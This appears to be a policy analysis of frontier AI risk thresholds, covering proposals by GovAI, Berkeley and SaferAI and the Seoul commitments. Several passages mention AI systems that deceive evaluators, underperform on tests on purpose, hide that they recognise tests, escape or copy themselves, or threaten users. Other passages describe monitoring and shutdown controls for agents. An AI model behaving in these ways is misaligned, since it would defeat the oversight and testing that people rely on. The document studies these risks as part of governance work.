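South Korea's science minister credited the commitments to the companies, working with the two host governments. The UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, includes his statement. It also quotes GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, but both praise the result as outsiders. No official record shows that any of the research groups helped to draft the commitments or the ministerial statement, and neither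 text cites their work.

Similarities in content are stronger evidence of influence for METR than for the others. ARC Evals' combination of limits set in advance, protections to match them and a promise to stop appears in the UK paper, to which its parent body contributed, and again in the commitments. The drafters are unlikely to have taken it from ISO 31000, which contains no such promise. But the idea may well have reached Seoul through the companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies of this kind and could sign without changing much. OpenAI's Anna Makanju said that the commitments would promote practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year".

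GovAI's documented role was contributing to the UK paper, but the government did not disclose who made which suggestions. The commitments did not include the paper's advice on risk acceptance criteria, a topic close to GovAI's interests. GovAI published its own detailed proposal for risk thresholds in June 2024, a month after the summit.

No evidence on record shows that SaferAI or Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity influenced the UK paper or the Seoul texts. SaferAI took part in the Paris discussion almost nine months after the companies had signed the commitments. Berkeley's researchers later used the commitments' term "intolerable" in their recommendations on risk, so in their case the summit influenced the research.

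## GovAI's 2024 proposal for risk thresholds

The Seoul commitments let each company decide what its thresholds should measure. In June 2024, a month after the summit, three GovAI researchers proposed an answer. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) noted that companies did not seem to use risk thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. The researchers wanted companies to settle first how much risk is too much, derive capability thresholds from that, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. (The OECD later gave the same title to its account of the expert discussion in Paris.)

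### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

The researchers give an example of a risk threshold: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A capability threshold for the same danger might be the ability to break into a certain kind of network. The researchers also consider compute thresholds, which are limits on the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk.

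Compute is the easiest of these to measure, because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is a crude guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to identify models that need further assessment. Capabilities take more work to measure, because tests have to be designed and run, but they are more closely related to potential harm. Estimating risk also requires knowledge of attackers, victims and defences that no test of the model can supply.

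Documents use these terms differently, which can make comparisons confusing. In their 2025 survey on thresholds, Schuett and colleagues count adequate safeguards as part of a capability threshold and reserve "red line" for a capability that no safeguard would make acceptable.

### Direct and indirect use

A company can use a risk threshold directly by estimating how much risk a release would create with the planned safeguards in place, then comparing that estimate with the threshold. It could commit to not releasing a model whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold, or it could treat the comparison as one consideration among several.

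With indirect use, the developer estimates risk earlier. It sets out the steps by which a model could lead to the harm, puts a figure on each step, and works out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to reach the limit. That capability becomes the threshold. Staff then only have to test whether a new model has that capability, without producing a new risk estimate in the weeks before launch.

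The main argument for risk thresholds is that they link the company's decisions to public harm in a principled way. Someone who proposes "the model can break into a simulated hospital network" as a limit still has to explain why a slightly weaker model would be acceptable. Risk thresholds also help a company spend its safety budget consistently. If it measures the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale, it can see when another million dollars would prevent more harm in one area than in the other.

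Koessler and colleagues add that a limit set in advance leaves a company less room to rationalise. This is a weaker argument for risk thresholds in particular, because a precise capability threshold set in advance would have the same effect.

The researchers acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Companies can also game the thresholds, since small changes to several uncertain inputs can bring an estimate under the limit, and outsiders would struggle to prove the changes wrong. Setting a threshold also means deciding how many deaths or how much damage is tolerable, and people disagree about that.

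As a compromise, GovAI proposes using risk thresholds indirectly for now. If risk estimates become more reliable, the thresholds should arguably play a more direct part in decisions. The Frontier Model Forum supports risk thresholds on much the same condition.

### Who should choose the number

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds. A company earns the revenue from its model while the public bears most of the harm, so the company benefits from a lenient threshold. How much harm to tolerate is also a question of values, and a developer's technical skill gives it no special authority to decide. Regulators already set such limits for nuclear reactors and aircraft. Since no regulator had done so for AI, the researchers asked companies to define thresholds in the meantime.

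The experts in the 2025 survey were less keen on governments alone setting thresholds, averaging −0.42 on a scale from −2 to 2. They were neutral (−0.03) on governments and companies setting them together, for instance with governments setting outer bounds. A regulator that consults widely before deciding would be consistent with GovAI's argument, and might satisfy many of these respondents too.

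Other industries have used several methods to set risk limits. Schuett and colleagues found similar, moderate support for relying on expert opinion (0.63), borrowing thresholds from other safety-critical industries (0.61) and weighing costs against benefits (0.59). Respondents were neutral (−0.02) on inferring the limit from the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. Their support for borrowing thresholds was not a firm endorsement, since they also agreed (0.82) that it is questionable whether other industries' thresholds apply to AI.

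Respondents favoured a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower limit below which no further safeguards are necessary (0.91). For risks between the two limits, they supported the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule from the UK government's 2023 guide. They wanted separate limits for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

### Working back from a limit to a capability

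This example uses invented figures to illustrate the indirect method. Suppose a developer fills GovAI's two blanks with $500 million and 1 percentage point a year. It assumes that 20 criminal groups a year will attack large companies, and that all of them will use the model once it is available. Without the model, they would break in 10 percent of the time. One break-in in 100 leads to losses of $500 million or more.

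Before the release, the chance of such a loss is about 20 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.02, or 2 percent a year. The limit allows it to rise to 3 percent. Dividing the tolerated increase by the other assumptions gives the largest acceptable rise in the success rate:

0.01 ÷ (20 attempts × 0.01 major losses per break-in) = 0.05

The model may therefore raise the groups' success rate by at most 5 percentage points, from 10 to 15 percent. A model would cross the developer's capability threshold if people of this skill could use it to break into a realistic corporate network more than 15 percent of the time.

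The same figures determine how much risk safeguards must remove once a model crosses the threshold. A model that would raise the success rate to 25 percent would add 3 points of risk, so safeguards would have to remove two-thirds of that.

Now suppose that the developer has misjudged the number of attempts by a factor of ten in either direction:

| Attempts a year | Largest acceptable rise in success rate | Success rate at the limit |
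|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 60% |
| 20 | 5 points | 15% |
| 200 | 0.5 points | 10.5% |

A tenfold error in the share of break-ins that cause major losses would have the same effect, because the two figures are multiplied. The developer could release a model that makes most attacks succeed under the estimates at the top of the table, but almost any help to attackers would rule out release under those at the bottom.

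The developer would also struggle to detect such a small effect. It would need about 700 teams working with the model and 700 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need about 58,000 of each to detect a rise to 10.5 percent. A developer is unlikely to run even the smaller trial, so in practice it would use automated tests and have to guess how the scores relate to real attacks.

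The calculation may also be incomplete, because it assumes that the model makes existing attackers more successful without creating new ones. If the model leads ten more groups to attempt attacks, for a total of 30, the yearly chance of a major loss reaches 3 percent even if no group's success rate improves. The model could then be far below the capability threshold when the risk is already at the limit.

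### Does the compromise survive poor estimates?

A later GovAI report, Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), gives an idea of how large the errors might be. Righetti worked in the opposite direction, from a stated capability to a yearly risk. He estimated how the risk of individuals or very small groups deliberately causing an epidemic would change if future AI systems gave them substantial help with laboratory work and planning, and no new safeguards were in place. The yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

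His 90 percent range for the higher probability runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, a more than eightyfold spread. If a regulator had allowed an increase of 1 percentage point, his central estimate would be just inside the limit, but the top of his range would exceed it more than tenfold, even after subtracting his highest baseline of 1.4 percent. Six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 0.6 percent and a range from 0.1 to 3.3 percent. They gave these figures while reviewing his analysis, so their broad agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

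Other evidence suggests that specialists misjudge this subject. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a forecasting study in which language models had already crossed capability thresholds that experts did not expect them to reach until after 2030. That error was about the pace of AI, however, so it is weaker evidence about whether the same people can estimate harm.

With errors this large, the compromise loses much of the appeal of risk thresholds. The company still relies on an unreliable estimate, but uses it when setting the capability threshold instead of when releasing the model. A threshold derived from a figure that could be wrong by a factor of ten is only loosely linked to harm. The company also cannot count on spending consistently across dangers, since its estimate for cyberattacks may be too high and its estimate for biological weapons too low.

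The developer keeps a written chain of assumptions that other people can correct. If police records later show 200 attempts a year where the developer assumed 20, the acceptable rise in the success rate must fall to a tenth of its former size. A developer that only promised to act on "significant" help to attackers would have nothing to recalculate. This advantage depends on the developer publishing its calculations, or at least showing them to a regulator.

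A cautious developer could base its threshold on the pessimistic end of each range. In the invented example, it would assume 200 attempts and allow a rise of half a point, which might rule out most useful models. The choice of how pessimistic to be then matters as much as the choice of how much risk to tolerate, and is just as much a question of values.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt that capability thresholds are much easier to evaluate reliably. Respondents agreed almost equally strongly that a lack of reliable risk estimates makes risk thresholds hard to use (1.23) and that the limits of current model tests make capability thresholds hard to use (1.21). They also favoured using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions (1.22) more than using them to set capability thresholds (0.56), roughly the reverse of GovAI's emphasis.

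Private-sector respondents, about a fifth of those who stated a sector, were neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.70). The private-sector group included some of the people who would have to derive the capability thresholds.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

GovAI's sample threshold limits an *increase* in risk, so it is incomplete without a baseline. Anderljung and Schuett (who now publishes as Jonas Freund) co-wrote the 2024 paper and returned to this issue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025). They and their colleagues consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure, because the total risk from a model is harder to estimate. A company might compare its model with what people can do without AI, with the models available in 2023, or with its own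 previous model. They worry about comparisons with a competitor's current model.

They found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks made such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. By October 2024, it had widened this exception to cover cases where another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause with more conditions in April 2025. It would have to confirm the situation rigorously, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

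Meta built the comparison into its threshold. A model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models from different companies could each avoid the label, because the scenario could still occur with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition.

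The companies' reasoning has some merit. If criminals can already get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, a developer that makes its model refuse more requests may lose customers without making anyone safer. But a developer that relies on this argument has to know that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic could not say for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold, even though it knew far more about that model than about anyone else's.

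It must also show that total risk would stay about the same. Criminals may not know about the weaker model, may find it awkward to switch, or may be able to do more harm by using both. The argument is even less likely to hold for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous health advice, more people come to harm when a second company with millions of users relaxes its safeguards as well. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, two such models could double that chance.

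Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose ten releases in a row each add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a major cyberattack, and each developer measures only from the previous release. All ten stay within a 1-point limit, but the chance rises by 10 points. A fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023, would stop one company from doing this, but not ten companies from each adding a full point. Limiting the total requires somebody who can see every developer's contribution, which strengthens GovAI's case for regulators beyond the argument about legitimacy.

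Williams and colleagues want more analysis and public debate before anyone accepts this as good practice, though they do not ask companies to abandon it outright. They point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### How far the proposal travelled

Specialists in thresholds clearly read the 2024 paper. The OECD ran a public consultation alongside the survey, and its 45 participants recommended 79 publications and other resources. They named *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* most often, 11 times. The participants were interested enough in thresholds to answer questions about them, so the count is little evidence of the paper's reach among companies or legislators. GovAI reports a growing number of requests for advice in 2025, including from companies writing their safety policies, but it does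 not name the companies or describe what they changed.

In July 2026, two years after the proposal, the Future of Life Institute found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. The institute considered Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed but urged the company to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

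## Berkeley's standards profile and its recommendations on intolerable risk

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted an existing government framework for developers of the most capable models, whereas GovAI started from the question of how much harm is acceptable. The center's researchers later recommended specific limits for what the Seoul commitments call intolerable risk.

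### NIST's framework and Berkeley's profile

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations of all kinds and groups work on AI risk into four functions. Under *govern*, an organisation sets policies and decides who is responsible for which risks. Under *map*, it identifies the risks of a system in the setting where people will use it. Under *measure*, it assesses how safe, secure, fair and otherwise trustworthy the system is. Under *manage*, it decides which risks to deal with first and whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each one.

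Guidance this general barely addresses the problems of frontier models. In November 2023, Berkeley's researchers published a more specific version, known as a profile. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) updated it as the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They wrote it mainly for the few companies that build large general-purpose models, including those that let anyone download a model and those that keep it for internal use. They expect using the profile to cost little for businesses that build products on someone else's model.

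Barrett and colleagues single out nine steps as the minimum:

| Function | Highest-priority steps |
|---|---|
| Govern | Take on the risk work that the company is better placed to do than others in the supply chain; report risk factors to users, regulators and others |
| Map | Identify foreseeable uses and misuses; set risk-tolerance thresholds; identify whether the model could have severe or catastrophic effects |
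| Measure | Have red teams (people who attack the model to find its weaknesses) test it; track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet |
| Manage | Review all of these steps before each major decision to proceed; apply controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits and staged release |

The profile builds on NIST's guidance on risk tolerance. In subcategory Map 1.5, NIST asks an organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance, which a developer could do by writing that its tolerance is "low". Barrett and colleagues ask for thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks, and they quote NIST's recommendation that development and deployment "cease in a safe manner" when, for example, severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present. They also connect the thresholds to decisions, so the developer of a model that is good at finding software flaws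 would check it against its limit on cyberattacks on hospitals before paying for a larger training run, and again before release.

The developer would still have to choose the limit, because the step contains no number. NIST's phrase "catastrophic risks are present" does not help much, since it could describe every frontier model or none, depending on how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a risk.

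Version 1.1 added material on models that deliberately underperform in tests, and a companion document that maps the guidance to the EU's AI Act and the Seoul commitments. Barrett and colleagues based some of the guidance on what OpenAI, DeepMind and Hugging Face were already doing, and acknowledge that good practice in the field is still immature. A company that follows the profile may therefore be doing little more than its competitors did a few years earlier.

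### The 2026 profile for AI agents

In February 2026, the centre published a separate profile, written by six authors, for AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the six thought guidance written for models was not enough for agents, because the danger also depends on which tools an agent can use and which other agents it interacts with.

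The Berkeley researchers grade autonomy from level 0, where a person directly controls the system, to level 5, where the user only observes. At levels 4 and 5, an organisation needs an emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and a permission system. Automated monitors handle routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee reviews the most critical cases. If people cannot follow an agent's reasoning well enough, the organisation should treat the agent as untrusted and restrict its access.

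Testing each agent separately is not enough, because agents that are safe alone can cause harm together, for instance by passing a malicious instruction from one to the next. The authors acknowledge that their controls have drawbacks. Comprehensive logs can become a form of surveillance. Managing agents also takes more resources than managing general-purpose models, and competitive pressure may discourage companies from committing those resources.

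### Eight kinds of intolerable risk

Berkeley's work on thresholds began in November 2024 with a roundtable and a working paper that covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After a workshop that December, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) widened the scope in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They had come to think that the most likely insidious harms would build up gradually, as organisations adopted AI in areas such as hiring and lending. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice, published in December 2024, was consistent with this view.

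Their recommended thresholds, in shortened form, are:

| Category | The risk is intolerable if the model... |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | is substantially more useful for an attack than sources such as the internet and technical manuals |
| Cyberattacks | can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or exposes new kinds of target |
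| Autonomy | can copy itself or escape, carry out critical steps in improving AI models, substantially speed up sensitive research, or help develop lethal autonomous weapons |
| Persuasion and manipulation | makes fraud more effective than existing techniques do, or produces misinformation that causes immediate severe harm |
| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety |
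| Toxicity | produces illegal toxic content on request, or has output strongly linked to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
| Discrimination | exceeds industry limits on bias and causes a substantial disparity in outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | can displace many jobs without measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups destitute |

Raman and colleagues want thresholds that prevent harm, but several of their thresholds would not. A developer can test before release whether a model helps with weapons, but can learn only afterwards whether the model's output has incited large-scale violence. The threshold for job losses also depends on welfare policy, which no developer controls.

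The Berkeley researchers' main principle for setting limits is to leave a margin of safety. They distinguish between detectable, substantial and severe increases in risk, and would set the limit at "substantial". Setting it at "detectable" would penalize companies for testing carefully. A developer should still treat a small increase as a reason to investigate further.

Raman and colleagues would also compare a model with what people can do without AI, and not only with other models, to avoid the gradual build-up of risk that Williams and colleagues later described. Raman and colleagues are particularly concerned about models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw them.

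More controversially, they argue that some thresholds should apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because users could bypass nearly all those available in early 2025. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments, which take safeguards into account, because a developer might have to withhold a model whose safeguards worked. The rule is easiest to defend for downloadable models, because users can remove their safeguards.

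### From a weapons attack to a measurable trigger

The weapons category has the most developed limit, which is meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks. Such events are so rare that estimates of their likelihood vary widely. For example, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that an accidental laboratory release could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and critics disputed even that range.

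Raman and colleagues therefore measure how much a model would help an attacker. In a "human uplift" study, one group of participants plans a mock attack using only the internet, while a second group also has the model. Specialists then rate the plans. The risk is intolerable if, at any stage of an attack, the model does one of the following:

- It raises the estimated chance that an attempt succeeds by at least 25 percentage points.
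- It raises the plan's score for accuracy, completeness or a similar quality by at least 25 points out of 100.
- On other measures that use experts as the comparison, it closes at least half the gap between non-experts and experts, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

Suppose the internet-only group scores 30, the group with the model scores 52 and experts score 70. If the scores measure accuracy, the 22-point gain is below the limit. If the measure uses experts as the comparison, the model has closed 22 points of a 40-point gap, more than half, and the risk is intolerable. The developer's choice of scale could therefore determine whether it releases the model.

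Chance also affects the result. Raman and colleagues let the developer compare either the average gain or the top of its confidence interval with the limit, and recommend a larger study if the interval overlaps the limit. If the average gain is 15 points, with 25 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points in scores, the 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 29 points, so the developer cannot rule out a gain above the 25-point limit. With 100 people in each group and the same average gain, the interval narrows to about 8 to 22 points, and the model passes.

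The 25-point figure matches a warning level Anthropic used in its own tests. Anthropic's more serious "red line" was a model that brings a non-expert to expert level. Berkeley's researchers would stop at roughly the point where Anthropic issued a warning, so their limit is stricter. However, they did not derive it from a number of deaths that society might tolerate.

### What the limit gains and loses

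Raman and colleagues considered GovAI's case for thresholds based on estimates of likelihood and impact. They replied that for rare catastrophes, these estimates tend to produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. They recommended using several criteria together and aiming for thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

Their weapons limit is easier to apply than GovAI's method because a developer can run an uplift study without knowing how many people will attempt an attack. A tenfold error in the estimated number of attempts would leave the limit at 25 points, but in the earlier example of GovAI's method it moved the capability threshold a long way.

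But the limit doesn't depend on how many people a weapon would kill or how often groups would try to use it. Without those figures, nobody can say how many lives the margin of safety protects, or compare the limit with one on cyberattacks.

Small gains can also compound across stages. If an attack has four independent stages and the model raises the chance of success at each from 30 to 50 percent, the chance of completing all four rises from 0.8 to 6.3 percent. That is nearly an eightfold increase, yet neither the 20-point gain at each stage nor the overall gain of about 5 points reaches the limit. Raman and colleagues tell evaluators to consider how capabilities interact, but they give no rule for combining the results.

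Raman and colleagues faced a different difficulty in setting a numerical threshold for deception. Methods for detecting a deceptive model are immature, so they suggest testing whether a model can tell a test from real use, an ability it would need in order to deceive. A model that guesses would be right half the time. They would call the risk intolerable once a model is right 60 percent of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. However, a model that recognises tests could hide this by answering at random. They have high confidence in the verbal threshold and much less in the 60 percent figure, and they advise regulators to rely mainly on the verbal threshold.

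### Objections to the breadth and the wording

Developers keep their frameworks narrower because, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), many companies already have broad policies on AI risk, and frontier frameworks add scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, which conventional methods may not handle. Raman and colleagues object that focusing on the misuse of advanced capabilities neglects present harms and lets companies avoid accountability for gradual damage to society.

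Both positions have some merit, but Berkeley's broader list weakens the meaning of "intolerable". Companies promised at Seoul to stop when risks reached that point, whereas Raman and colleagues write that some of their thresholds should lead only to more risk management or to a ban on particular uses. That is a sensible response to a model that gives unreliable medical advice, but it makes "intolerable" cover both reasons to stop and reasons to take more care.

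The 2025 recommendations rely heavily on the word "substantial", which Raman and colleagues define only as greater than detectable, except in the weapons case. A year later, Berkeley's own researchers criticised developers for relying on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant" in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The same objection could be made to "substantial". Raman and colleagues had, however, presented the 2025 thresholds as a starting point, to which others would add explicit risk tolerances and estimates of likelihood.

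Jackson and colleagues also fault companies for treating a threshold as a yes-or-no line when the risk on either side is probabilistic. They found a few numbers in the companies' policies. Magic's cyber threshold includes a tenfold cut in the cost of finding certain flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key hacking tasks. The company later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

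They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with a probability attached to each link. In an invented example, test results suggest a 70 percent chance that a model can write convincing personalised scam emails. If it can, 12 percent of recipients will fall for them; if it cannot, 5 percent will. The expected rate is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 5 = 9.9 percent. If a better test raises the 70 percent to 90, the expected rate becomes 11.3 percent. Such calculations let the developer see how close it is to a limit and which assumption matters most.

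This brings Berkeley closer to GovAI's position, although Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing and do not recommend a definitive threshold. The method shows how uncertain the estimates are, but they still depend on the quality of the inputs.

The two groups largely agree on who should decide. Raman and colleagues want governments to set acceptable levels of harm and developers to prove that they stay below those levels. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) cite Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. They welcome the disclosure but object that Google alone chose the level, judged whether the model had passed it and decided what to do.

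### Evidence of reach

When NIST asked for advice on a generative AI companion to its framework, UC Berkeley submitted a comment recommending its own profile. The comment is little evidence of influence, since it does not show that NIST used the profile. The documented borrowing is by Berkeley from NIST. After NIST published its companion in July 2024, Barrett and colleagues added actions from it to version 1.1 of the profile.

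The evidence on developers comes from Berkeley itself. Barrett and colleagues report that companies building large models commented on drafts of the profile, and people from industry attended the events on thresholds. Attendance did not imply endorsement, and neither the comments nor the attendance shows that a company changed its policy. Berkeley's researchers cite Anthropic's 25-point figure as earlier than their own, so the shared figure is not a sign that Berkeley influenced Anthropic.

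Barrett and colleagues adapted guidance from ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on AI risk management, and matched their own steps to its clauses. This is evidence that the committee that wrote the standard influenced Berkeley.

Around the time of the first profile, the Berkeley researchers called for mandatory standards that would include criteria for unacceptable risk, in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press. Jackson and colleagues now cite California's SB 53 as a law that requires developers to specify thresholds for catastrophic risk. The similarity between the proposal and the law is weak evidence that Berkeley shaped the law, since METR, GovAI and the governments at the Seoul summit had all called for thresholds.

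## SaferAI's objection to responsible scaling and the framework it proposed instead

SaferAI criticized responsible scaling before GovAI or Berkeley had proposed any thresholds. On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, its founder, Siméon Campos, posted *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) under the name simeon_c. He had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and about ten months working on AI standards in European and international committees. Anthropic was then the only developer with a responsible scaling policy, which was about a month old.

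Campos started from the principle that a company manages risk by showing that the risk is below an acceptable level. On this view, a company that doesn't understand its product has failed, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Engineers can show that a nuclear plant is very unlikely to cause a large catastrophe because they know how it works and how it fails. Nobody could do the same for a model such as GPT-5, which had not yet been released. Campos also treated small failures as warnings. He cited Bing's chatbot, which had threatened users after months of testing, and quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, before which engineers had seen unexplained erosion on flights that ended safely.

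He then set ARC Evals' proposal beside ISO 31000:

| Responsible scaling | Counterpart in ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: which capabilities make further scaling unsafe | Risk criteria | A reason to think that a model below the limits is safe |
| Protections, and tests for early warning signs | Risk analysis and evaluation | An estimate of the risk, and a systematic search for risks, including those from combined capabilities |
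| Response: a pause if protections fall behind | Risk treatment | An acceptable level of risk that shows when protections are sufficient |
| Accountability | Monitoring, review and reporting | Reports to the people at risk before the company exposes them to it |

The comparison is damaging because ISO 31000 is undemanding. Campos acknowledged that most people working on EU standards consider it weak, and risk specialists from fields such as medical devices consider it extremely weak. But the comparison is also slightly too generous to ISO 31000, which allows very lenient criteria and lacks ARC Evals' promise to stop. Campos wanted to keep that promise and the tests for dangerous capabilities within a conventional risk-management process.

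### Three charges and some remedies

Campos's main objection was that the policies set thresholds without giving likelihoods. Anthropic had written that a level 3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own outside the company. Campos replied that it matters a great deal whether "unlikely" means one in 10, one in 100 or one in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a likelihood as low as one in 1,000, and he found the other two alarming. If the event then happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

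He made the same objection to one of ARC Evals' sample limits, which is reached when a model enables most people with a life sciences degree to match specialists with PhDs at developing a biological weapon. Without a stated level of acceptable harm, he argued, there is no way to tell whether a model that enabled only 10 percent of them to do so would be acceptable.

Campos also argued that the policies had no process for making their list of risks comprehensive. He pointed to Chernobyl, where engineers had not thought the accident possible, and Fukushima, where many things went wrong at once. A developer that tests only for a few capabilities chosen in advance could miss dangers like these. He asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers how likely a level 3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year, and their answers were above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent. He did not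 report how many people he asked or how he chose them, so the figures are poor evidence of the actual risk.

Campos's third objection was to what he called the "white knight clause". This lets a developer exceed its own limits if it fears that a less careful rival will otherwise get ahead, provided it justifies the decision to its board, employees and the government. Campos argued that every company sees itself as the responsible one. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind would each argue that they must stay at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would argue that they must spread the technology to prevent a concentration of power. He noted that Anthropic had adopted only a weak version of the clause. Anthropic widened its exception a year later, though on somewhat different grounds.

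Some of Campos's remedies concerned how companies presented their policies. He wanted them to call the policies "voluntary safety commitments", admit that they could not show the measures were enough, and say what regulation would be enough. He also suggested that a company could promise to adopt stricter measures if all its large competitors did so under reliable enforcement.

His most substantial remedy was an independent risk assessment. An outside body would choose a panel of forecasters, risk-management experts and AI specialists with a representative range of views. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that each of several states steals a level 3 model, what would follow from a theft, and how likely a catastrophe is before the level 4 tests raise an alarm. The method would be public, though some answers might have to stay private. A panel like this could have settled what Anthropic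 meant by "unlikely", but its estimates would still have been subject to the large errors GovAI later found in estimates of biological risk.

Campos thanked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for comments on the post, so the company knew of the objections early. The acknowledgment does not show that Anthropic changed anything in response.

### The defence of responsible scaling

Two prominent supporters of responsible scaling had made their case earlier that month. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, argued that general calls for a pause gave companies and governments nothing specific to do, whereas a scaling policy states what would start and end a pause. He thought companies would accept strict conditions on future models more readily than on products they already sold. Once most companies had signed up, he argued, governments could easily impose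 the same rules on the rest.

Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, said voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation but would make it more likely. He estimated that a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold.

Neither Hubinger nor Christiano said much in answer to the objection about likelihoods. In a reply beneath Campos's post, Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient and said that nobody's support for them depended on their being sufficient. Christiano hoped for tests with a clearer relationship to risk. He also put the chance that Anthropic's level 3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%", which leaves a chance of well under 10% that it would trigger too late. His estimate supports Campos's demand for figures, because other people can dispute a number more precisely than the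 word "unlikely".

Hubinger's arguments partly answer the objection about comprehensiveness. He expected most dangerous capabilities to improve together, so a test for one should give warning of the others. Researchers could check whether the capabilities did improve together. If he was right, a developer would not need a complete list of them. But the argument does not cover dangers that arise outside the model, such as a manager who delays a shutdown or a monitor that nobody has updated.

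The white knight clause went largely undefended. Christiano came closest to defending it when he warned about a pause that covered large training runs in the West but not the production of new chips. Progress might then be faster later, because developers would have more hardware, and AI development might move to laxer countries. This is a reason to worry about pausing alone, but it does not explain why a company with a commercial interest in continuing should decide whether to continue. Christiano conceded almost all of the objection to the name "responsible scaling", since he thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction is not "responsible".

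Hubinger thought the real disagreement was about how the policies would affect regulation, which he said Campos had covered in one small paragraph. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to give governments repeated chances to improve weak rules. Campos thought there would be too little time for that. He also thought policymakers would struggle to tell a strong policy from a weak one, because the difference lay in details that the policies did not quantify.

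Later events partly support both sides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares company policies with two official texts that contain similar provisions: California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which requires measurable tiers of risk. Governments did build on the voluntary policies, as Hubinger and Christiano predicted. However, the California law requires developers to describe thresholds of their own choosing, which is close to the outcome Campos feared. He much preferred the European text, which he called a major success in an August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*.

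### The framework of February 2025

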